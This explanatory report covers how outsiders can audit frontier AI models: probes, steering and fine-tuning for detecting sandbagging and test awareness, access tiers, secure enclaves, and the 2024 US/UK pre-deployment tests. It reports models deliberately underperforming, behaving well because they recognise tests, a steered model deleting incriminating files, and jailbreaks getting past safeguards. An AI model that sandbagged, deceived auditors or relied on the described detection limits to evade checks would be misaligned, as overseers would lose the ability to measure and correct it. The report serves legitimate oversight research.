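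Probes gave better evidence than transcripts. They indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks, and more consistently than in any other model. But harmless habits of speech also triggered the probes, and the team did not trust the results enough to act on them. The auditors had no good way to check what their probes were measuring, so access to activations was of little use to them.

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference. The team trained each model on a single correct answer to a task and checked whether its scores on that task jumped. Cedar's scores rose by roughly as much as it had been holding back. But a benign model's score on hard science questions also rose, by 10 percentage points, so a jump did not prove sandbagging.

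Fine-tuning also led the team to clear Oak by mistake. The team trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking exercises and became less suspicious. It ran out of time to train Oak directly on a hacking exercise. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training on one example from the right task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, and this didn't require proof that they had been holding back. That may be enough for an agency that needs to know what a model can do.

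The experiment had only one blue team, which had already spent 160 hours on the models before it could fine-tune them. The researchers trained the models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might. A model that arrived at sandbagging through its own reasoning might reveal this in its chain of thought, or it might resist fine-tuning better. In an easier trial game, where the red team made only a minimal effort, the blue team spent 40 person-hours using text alone. It caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no benign model. Black-box methods may therefore be adequate when nobody has tried to defeat them.

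### Testing whether good behaviour depends on being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Developers with access to a model's activations can also weaken the internal signs that it recognizes a test, then run the test again. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports such an experiment, using 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. In over 80% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none.

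The researchers then chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that described a scenario as fictional and one that described it as real. They steered the model away from each direction in turn.

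Steering along each direction made the model mention a test less often. Some directions also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files that it had refused to delete without steering, although its original answer had not mentioned a test. Steering along ten random features caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

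In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, which could easily be chance. In a test about financial crime, it stayed at zero. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly, and in some cases misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4.

The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 attempts, and the researchers had set the steering strength to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning, or weakened something related to ethics as well as its recognition of tests. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that its behaviour had also improved for other reasons.

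An outsider with an API would have seen a perfect score and many remarks about testing, and could not easily have told whether the two were connected. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the difference deeper access makes. The researchers could steer two models, and suppressing the models' awareness of being tested did not increase their self-preserving answers. They could not steer Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave few such answers but often mentioned being tested, so they could not tell whether it had behaved well or had only recognised the test.

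Reading the chain of thought would not fully solve the problem. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, does not always verbalise its awareness of tests. It also says that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, can largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effect on the model's behaviour has so far been modest. In all these cases, the evidence comes from the company that built the model.

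### What auditors can trade for access

Auditors who cannot see inside a model may be able to make up for it with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying three resources together:

- access, ℓ: how much of the model's calculation the auditor sees, from the answer alone to the scores behind it and then one hidden layer after another;
- data, n: how many queries the auditor can make;
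- compute, p: how many parameters the auditor's probe has. The probes here are small neural networks, not the simple linear kind.

For each combination, the researchers trained probes to do an audit task and recorded the score P(ℓ, n, p). They then drew curves connecting combinations with the same score. If a curve connects much access and few queries with little access and many queries, an auditor can trade access for queries, or the reverse.

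| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor asks | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer pass off the model's response to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Size of the query budget | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 up to 3,000 for each language model |
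| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and a larger probe | Access | One hidden layer, then more examples |

The paper counts layers from the output inward, the reverse of the order in which the model computes them, so the first hidden layer the auditor gets is the one closest to the output. In the language models, that layer is 97% of the way through the network, and the next ones are at 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 20%.

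**Fairness.** The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average prediction for one group and for another. More queries reduced the average error in estimating it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Simple statistics explain why queries matter so much. If the model says yes to about half of each group, and the auditor splits *n* queries evenly between the groups, the standard error of the estimated gap is

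√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n.

That is 0.10 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000. The answers already contain the information the auditor needs, and the main problem is having too few of them.

A dishonest developer can **swap answers** by replacing the model's response to one input with its response to another, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, probes stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. On average, access to the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

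Access determined the outcome of this task, which matters when auditors don't trust the company. But the simulated developer handed over real activations from the other input, and a more determined developer might try to forge them. The models were also far smaller than language models.

In the lie-detection test, language models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Giving the probe the hidden layer nearest the output raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

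| | 100 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 examples did slightly better than one with access to no hidden layers and 3,000 examples. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when there were 3,000 examples. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral, whose lies were hard to detect from text, but only 0.08 for Gemma.

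The successful probes needed little data from inside the model. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the whole reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. A company could supply these numbers without giving outsiders anything close to a copy of the model.

The probes performed much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More access or more examples sometimes made results worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. In a real investigation, nobody can be sure that the suspected lie resembles the ones used to train the probe.

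The study covers only auditors who read activations. They could not use steering or fine-tuning, which produced the clearest gains in the Anthropic and UK experiments. The finding that more access soon stops helping therefore applies to reading more layers, not to white-box access as a whole.

Queries can be enough when a model is simple. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in 24 small models that predict outcomes for stroke patients, such as a sudden change in predicted risk at an arbitrary age. Using only queries, GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits and took a median of 16 minutes. Also giving it the weights of two of the models barely improved its description of what those models computed.

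The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but small. The audited models had only 25 inputs, and each flaw affected many patients. A language model accepts far more possible inputs, and a hidden behaviour may appear in response to very few of them.

### Which questions in a crisis justify deeper access

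To tell officials how often a model does something, auditors mostly need queries and computing power. After an incident, they might rerun the same kind of task thousands of times to see whether the failure was a fluke. Access to the model's activations would add little to that measurement. The auditors would still need the exact version of the model and a realistic copy of its tools and instructions.

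After a sudden jump in capability, auditors should first request fine-tuning access and a version of the model with reduced safeguards. They do not need to read activations. The UK experiment suggests that a few good examples of the task in question, written by someone with the right expertise, can reveal abilities that weeks of prompting might miss.

White-box access is most justified when a model behaves well but may have recognised that it was being tested. More prompts cannot settle whether that is why it behaved well, because the model may recognise those as tests too. Auditors need to change the model's activations and compare the effect on its behaviour with the effect of random changes. This gives them an estimate of how much the good behaviour depends on recognising the test, but it does not guarantee how the model will behave in the real world.

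Auditors who suspect that someone tampered with a model should ask for the training data and an earlier checkpoint along with the weights. A company that shares the weights but not the data may be withholding the more useful of the two. Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors found nothing until they knew whom the model served, which is what investigators would be trying to discover.

If outsiders doubt that a company is showing them the model's real responses, more queries through the company's interface may not help. They need either control over the computer that runs the model or internal evidence that the company would find hard to fake. A lie detector based on activations could help people choose which transcripts to read first, but it performs too poorly on unfamiliar lies to settle what happened.

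In all these cases, auditors need to have their tools ready before the crisis. The UK blue team could prepare its methods before the timed audit began, and it still ran out of time for the one test that would have exposed Oak.

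## How can outsiders study a model's internals without holding its weights?

Outsiders can probe, steer or fine-tune a model that stays on its developer's servers. They need a way to send experiments to the model, and the developer needs a way to control what they receive in return. There are four main ways to arrange this, and in an emergency a company could offer some of them much sooner than others.

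### From structured access to a research API

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that a model is both information and a tool. The weights are a file that can be copied and, on the right computer, run to do tasks such as writing an essay. Publishing the file gives away both the information and the tool, but a developer who keeps it on a server can let outsiders use the model in limited ways and revoke their access later.

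Publishing only part of a system works badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for that code online had the whole chatbot, and the rest got no text.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who can use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by retraining the model or building their own copy. The main example in Shevlane's chapter on structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers used through an API, but Shevlane also suggested letting academics run interpretability tests on a private model. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a blog post about the chapter, Shevlane compared this to research on health records, in which researchers submit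 code and get back results. Shevlane left open how much of a model's workings a company can expose without enabling an attacker to steal the model.

Bucknall and Trager tried to find out what researchers would need from such a service. They surveyed 66 papers, consisting of safety research from five AI organisations and papers that cited it. In 32 of the papers, researchers studied models that they or their organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers was among these 32. Seven of the 12 researchers they interviewed, all academics, said that access helped determine which projects they took on.

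They sorted access into five kinds:

- **Sampling:** getting outputs and token probabilities, and controlling how the system picks tokens.
- **Fine-tuning:** using a standard or custom loss.
- **Inspecting:** reading weights, activations and gradients.
- **Modifying:** changing weights or activations.
- **Meta:** getting training data, checkpoints, facts about how the company built the model, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size.

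Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a research API covering much of this list. The API would keep old model versions available and give trusted researchers more access than others. But it would not let researchers inspect or modify internals, which probes and steering require, because Bucknall and Trager considered this access too sensitive and the methods that use it too immature. The immaturity argument is weaker now that Anthropic has used steering in its own pre-release tests.

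### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which cover information and time as well as the model. Each level includes everything in the one before. They wanted to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice promises outside evaluators.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and outputs before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any data; sampling settings; token probabilities; the filters' verdicts | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss; the filters themselves |
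| Information | System prompt; topics in the training data; how the safeguards work and perform; statements about internal tests | Settings for tools and sampling; detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data; design of the software around the model; full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
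| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The match with the EU code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they warn that using "best practice" or "state of the art" methods may not be enough to comply with the code. Even AL1 gives researchers much more than a paying customer gets, since it includes the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without refusals. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today with existing safeguards. AL3 was more experimental, and in January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models.

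The access levels don't suit an evaluator who wants to run only one probe. The paper classes a limited view of activations as grey-box access but does not list activations under AL2, so the evaluator would have to ask for AL3. However, companies can give different levels of access to the model, information and time. In an emergency, evaluators would probably do better to request "activations from one layer for 2,000 prompts" than a whole level.

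### An API that returns activations

Through a research API, the researcher logs in with a special account, sends a prompt, and names a layer and a token position. The server runs the model, copies the activation vector at that point, and returns it with the answer. For steering, the researcher also sends a vector for the server to add to the activations. For fine-tuning, the researcher uploads examples and then sends prompts to a separate copy of the model that the company has trained on them.

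The activations a researcher requests do leave the company, so the company has to trust the researcher not to collect enough to reconstruct the model. It could limit the number of vectors, offer only certain layers, or compress the vectors before sharing them, as Goyal and colleagues did for their lie detectors. But a limit strict enough to prevent theft might leave too few activations to train a sparse autoencoder.

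Companies have already offered fine-tuning and token probabilities on leading models, and at least one has also had tools to read activations remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes Garçon, an internal Anthropic system from 2021 that let staff inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs whatever code its users write, which may be acceptable among colleagues, but Anthropic would need to restrict such a system before opening it to outsiders.

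### Sending the researcher's code to the model

A company can also keep the activations on its servers and run the researcher's analysis there. The non-profit OpenMined has built software for this called PySyft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes its use at Dailymotion, a French video site. Researchers wanted to know whether the site's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to write their code with. Its staff then reviewed the code and allowed it to run on the real data. The researchers learned, without seeing the real data, that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

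The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded US research service, does something similar with model internals. Researchers write an experiment on their own computers using a software library called NNsight, which records it as a graph of operations, such as "take the output of layer 40, multiply it by this vector and save the result". NNsight sends the graph to a server that already has the model loaded. The server inserts the operations into the model's calculation and returns only the values marked for saving. Changes to the model apply only to that run, so many researchers can share one loaded copy.

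Sharing a copy also saves time. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, swapping activations was faster through NDIF than on a university-style computing cluster for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

NDIF hosts open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 405B in a pilot. Its users can save activations, and no model owner reviews each experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could feasibly adopt their system while keeping model weights secret. A company with a closed model would probably want to add OpenMined's review step and stricter limits on what users can save.

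### One probe, from proposal to result

Suppose a company's new model has done well on its safety tests, and a university team wants to know whether the model recognised them as tests. The team plans to fit a linear probe to activation vectors of 8,000 numbers each. The experiment could use NDIF's software and OpenMined's review step as follows.

1. **Mock model.** The company gives the team a stand-in that accepts the same requests as the real model but returns random vectors.
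2. **Code.** The team writes 2,000 prompts. Half look like tests, half look like real work, and the two halves match in length and tone. Its code fits the probe on 1,600 prompts and tries it on the other 400. On the mock model, the probe should be right about half the time. A much higher score would reveal a bug, such as the code leaking the correct labels to the probe.
3. **Review.** The company checks what the code will send back. Returning every activation would release 16 million numbers, and returning the fitted probe would release 8,001. The team needs only 401: the probe's accuracy and its estimate for each of the 400 prompts. The company approves that version.
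4. **Run.** The server puts all 2,000 prompts through the real model, fits and scores the probe, and deletes the activations.
5. **Release.** The company confirms that the output contains only the 401 approved numbers and sends it to the team.

Say the probe is right on 376 of the 400 prompts, or 94%. The team then asks the company to run the same probe on 100 transcripts from the original safety tests, and gets back an estimate for each. If most are close to 1, the model probably represented those situations as tests. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the team submits a third experiment, which steers the model away from the probe's direction and returns only the number of times it misbehaved. As a control, the code does the same with random directions.

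If each review takes two days, the team needs six days for three short experiments. The company could save most of that time by approving in advance a template that lets the team change the prompts but not the code or the output format.

People who can study a model can usually also use it. This method partly solves that problem because it returns only numbers. The team could probe a helpful-only version of the model without receiving any text from it.

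However, the company sees everything the team does. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that many proposals for secure audits protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's. A company could train its next model on the team's prompts, or learn from the code what investigators suspect. It can also refuse any experiment, which is why Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop. The team also has to trust that the company ran the code on the right model.

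### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a company and an evaluator can share an enclave that hides each side's secrets from the other and shows what software ran.

The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses this number to sign a report containing fingerprints of the software in the enclave. The fingerprints change if anyone alters the software. One party starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer, and both parties check the report against the software they agreed on. The company then sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tests. Each side reviews and approves the other's code, the enclave runs it, and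 the result goes to whichever party they agreed on.

Both sides may also want to keep some of their code secret. They can hide parts of it if the software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

In 2024, OpenMined tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK institute, using GPT-2, an old model that was already public, and biology questions that were also public. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne note that the design let evaluators see the model's architecture but not its weights.

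In the November 2026 pilot by Trask and colleagues, both sides had real secrets to protect. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts.

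This test examined the model's answers and not its internals, although in principle the two sides could approve code that fits a probe inside the enclave. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics chip. Trask and colleagues say the largest models will need clusters of protected machines, which they have not yet tried.

The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the general design requires. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the signed report. Part of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to go ahead even though it could not inspect all of the code. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run a private benchmark this way, but weaker evidence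 that an enclave would satisfy investigators who distrust the company.

### Working on company premises

An evaluator can also go to the company and use the tools its researchers use. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already apply to visiting auditors. The company screens the evaluators, escorts them, and gives them accounts that expire automatically and provide access only to what they need. It disables wireless connections on outside devices, logs which files the evaluators open, and shows them sensitive documents in a reading room.

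The evaluators leave with their notes, any results the company lets them take, and whatever they remember. Software can't stop them from remembering trade secrets, so the company has to trust them personally and rely on confidentiality agreements. But the evaluators can change an experiment as soon as they see a surprising result and ask staff what it means.

Some companies now host outside evaluators, but working on site does not guarantee access to activations. According to Trask and colleagues, evaluators usually need a deep relationship with a company, such as being its employees, to get direct access to weights. Evaluators employed this way can see the most, but may find it hardest to convince the public that they are independent.

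### What a company could start within days

| | What leaves the building | What the developer must trust | Use on leading closed models | Could it start in days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Answers, token probabilities and any activations requested | Researchers, and its own limits on outputs | Yes for fine-tuning and token probabilities | Yes for features it has only switched off; otherwise it must build them first |
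| Code sent to the model | Approved results | Its own review of code and outputs | NDIF runs open-weight models | Only if the system already exists |
| Secure enclave | Results, and encrypted weights if the enclave is elsewhere | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the enclave's software | Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Only if the system already exists |
| Company premises | Notes, approved results and memories | The evaluators | Yes, though not always with internals | Yes, with vetted people and agreements ready |

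If a company has prepared nothing, the most realistic option is for outside researchers to work on its premises, because its own researchers already have the tools there. The company could admit a few people while it adapts its internal systems for remote use. Restoring access to a feature such as token probabilities might also take only days if the software still supports it.

Faster software would not remove all the delays. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed enclave evaluations more than computing did. A company could handle both before an emergency by signing a standing agreement with several evaluators and approving standard experiments, such as fitting a probe, on an older model.

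### The developers' objections

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce on these risks with funding from Google. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from AI companies. It rates how much each type of access contributes to seven security risks and to the real-world misuse that may follow.

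| Risk | Prompts and outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting round safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
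| Access that continues after it should end | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Real-world misuse | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The "Reading internals" category covers access to both weights and activations. Someone who can download the weights can steal the model, but that is little evidence of what someone could do with 401 numbers from a probe. The table is more useful for deciding which safeguards to apply than for deciding whether to allow a particular experiment.

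**Theft of weights** is the most serious objection, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is a good argument for keeping the weights under the company's control instead of handing out copies. But any new interface gives attackers another way in. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves, export-blocking environments, hardware security keys, and logins that expire automatically.

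Companies also worry that detailed outputs could reveal a model piece by piece. Researchers have already recovered part of a commercial language model through its API, and Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate the weights without much difficulty. The best safeguard is to return less information, such as a score instead of a vector or a count instead of a transcript. This works well for planned experiments but makes exploratory work harder, because researchers often need to look at many activations before they know which result to request. Companies can also review query patterns to catch anyone collecting outputs for a purpose other than their stated research.

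Even an experiment that returns little data may expose **trade secrets**. To write code for a particular layer, a researcher normally needs to know how many layers the model has and how long its vectors are. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought researchers could map some internal processes without seeing the actual numbers, while another thought any such service would reveal a lot about the architecture. A company could hide some details by letting researchers ask for "the layer two-thirds of the way through". It could also share more under a confidentiality agreement, but Bucknall and Trager note that this may stop researchers from publishing results that depend on the secret, which would defeat much of the purpose of bringing in outsiders during a crisis of trust.

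The risk of misuse depends more on what researchers can make the model do than on how much of it they can see. Fine-tuning and helpful-only versions can give a malicious user new abilities, whereas a probe's scores give very little practical help. Hurel and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting how long they can test safeguards, and requiring them to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. They also recommend fine-tuning in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Outsiders who can alter only a separate copy there cannot tamper with the model that customers use.

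All of these safeguards take staff time, which is scarce in an emergency. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate with evaluators and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Hurel and colleagues also propose that evaluators pass a security assessment before they get access. If a company starts those assessments only once an emergency has begun, even evaluators who could start work the same day will be delayed.

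## What did the 2024 testing agreements with the US and UK institutes provide?

OpenAI and Anthropic settled some terms of access with governments well before any emergency. In August 2024, they promised the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The UK institute had been seeking similar access since 2023. The two institutes then jointly tested two new models and published long reports on both. Their testers sent text to the models and graded the replies, so they could not use probes or steering, which require access to a model's internals.

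### The UK's early promises

In June 2023, several developers agreed to give the UK government priority access to their models for safety testing, according to TIME magazine. At a summit in Bletchley Park that November, nine AI companies agreed to let government institutes test models before release.

Nobody published the terms, and people soon disagreed about whether the companies were keeping their word. In February 2024, the UK institute said it had begun testing advanced systems before release, according to Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). But the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, later cited other Politico reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained about companies having to jump through hoops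 in every country and said their main relationship was with the US institute.

UK AISI gave a more positive account in 2024, saying it had tested a frontier model before deployment and seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts could be true if the institute had tested one model from one company. Neither side could easily correct a wrong report, because companies keep details of unreleased models secret. By June, Anthropic was cooperating. It said the UK institute had tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute.

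### The US agreements of August 2024

The US institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, dated 29 August 2024, announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. The institute would receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and would work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements.

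The companies signed voluntarily, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. If a company had withheld a model, the institute would have had little leverage beyond the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

NIST announced the memoranda without publishing their text. It did not say how long before release the access would begin, what would count as a major model, or whether "access" meant more than sending prompts. It also did not say whether a company had to wait for the results before releasing the model. The announcement ties access to public release, so it is unclear whether the promise covers models that a company builds only for its own staff.

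### How the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The second was OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests and gave the company its initial findings before release. The public reports followed on 19 November and 18 December.

According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects except safeguards. For both models, the testers asked questions with known answers, assigned practical tasks, and had scientists examine the model's work.

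For the practical tasks, the institutes ran the model as an agent. In their full report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a loop of three steps:

1. The testers' software sends the model a text prompt containing the task, a list of tools, and the results of any earlier steps.
2. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed action.
3. The software turns the action into a command, runs it on an isolated virtual computer, and adds the result to the next prompt.

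The loop repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps. Before the main tests, staff ran the agent on practice tasks and fixed any prompts or settings that limited its performance.

The institutes compared each model with others that were already public. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude.

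| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

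In the third row, 0% means the agent did not improve the machine-learning model, and 100% means it matched the best human improvement. The other rows show the share of tasks solved.

Most of these differences are small, and some of the task sets were small too. In the o1 hacking tests, the model had ten attempts at each task and passed if any of them succeeded. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of passing. This is a sensible way to score hacking, because an attacker can often see whether an attempt has worked and try again.

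On the US challenges, o1 solved 18 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The full o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives o1's score a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39). But o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, so its results differed from those of the best comparison model on only four challenges. This is weak evidence that o1 was better, because if the two models had been equally good, each would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four, and o1 would have solved all four one time in 16.

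The UK institute's apprentice level means the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience. The tests included only 13 tasks at this level, so the gap between 36% and 46% is about one task. The summary at the start of the o1 report lists o1's score as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's page list it as 36%.

Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on almost every category of multiple-choice biology research questions. When the US institute let it use software tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

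Both institutes found ways around Claude's safeguards. The US institute used public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and they usually worked. The UK institute also used private jailbreaks and reported that it could routinely get past the safeguards on the version it tested.

### What the testers could not establish

Both institutes warned against reading the results as a verdict on whether a model was safe to release. Their tests had covered a few subjects, and they called their findings preliminary. Anyone deciding whether to release a model in an emergency would still have had to decide on other grounds.

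The reports describe the length of access only as a "limited period". The UK institute said it did not have enough time to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities. It had tried only one design of hacking agent, and only two of its 47 hacking tasks were at expert level. None matched the skills of a state-backed attacker. Both institutes also spent much less on each task than a human professional would have cost, so a well-funded user might have got more out of the models.

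The version of o1 the testers received often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers, so they changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The 50% score for software engineering may therefore partly reflect the faults of an unfinished model. In a crisis, the same problem could lead officials to mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

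Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledges the joint tests and a separate assessment by METR. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions that the institutes tested o1 but leaves out the results, which the institutes published 13 days after the release.

### Did they get more than query access?

The methods in both reports need only prompts and outputs. The testers could also set how randomly the model picked its words, but that was an ordinary API feature at the time. They write that Claude's output normally began with a visible chain of thought. For o1, they say only that they received the model's output, so it is unclear whether they could read the reasoning that OpenAI hid from customers.

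The US and UK institutes got to test an early version of o1 that did not yet have all the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. Some were missing because the model was unfinished, and access to it was not the same as access to a helpful-only version.

Fine-tuning o1 on a few examples of correct tool use might have shown how much of its poor score came from formatting. Fine-tuning similarly brought out hidden abilities in the UK institute's later sandbagging experiment.

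Apart from early access to the models, the US institute's main advantage over an ordinary customer was its access to government experts. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reviewed transcripts of o1's hacking attempts. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Few university groups could assemble such a team, particularly for work on an unreleased model.

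Access became somewhat deeper in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their outside testing. OpenAI replied that the US institute had tested o3, a reasoning model released that April, on hacking and biology. It said the UK institute had tested o3 on hacking, chemistry, biology and its ability to act autonomously, and had also examined an early version of the safeguards.

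OpenAI reported that the deepest access it gave any outside evaluator was to a helpful-only or base model with no filters, but it did not say which evaluators received this. The questionnaire listed two deeper levels, fine-tuning without screening and direct access to activations or weights. OpenAI selected neither, so by its own account no outsider examined o3's internals before release.

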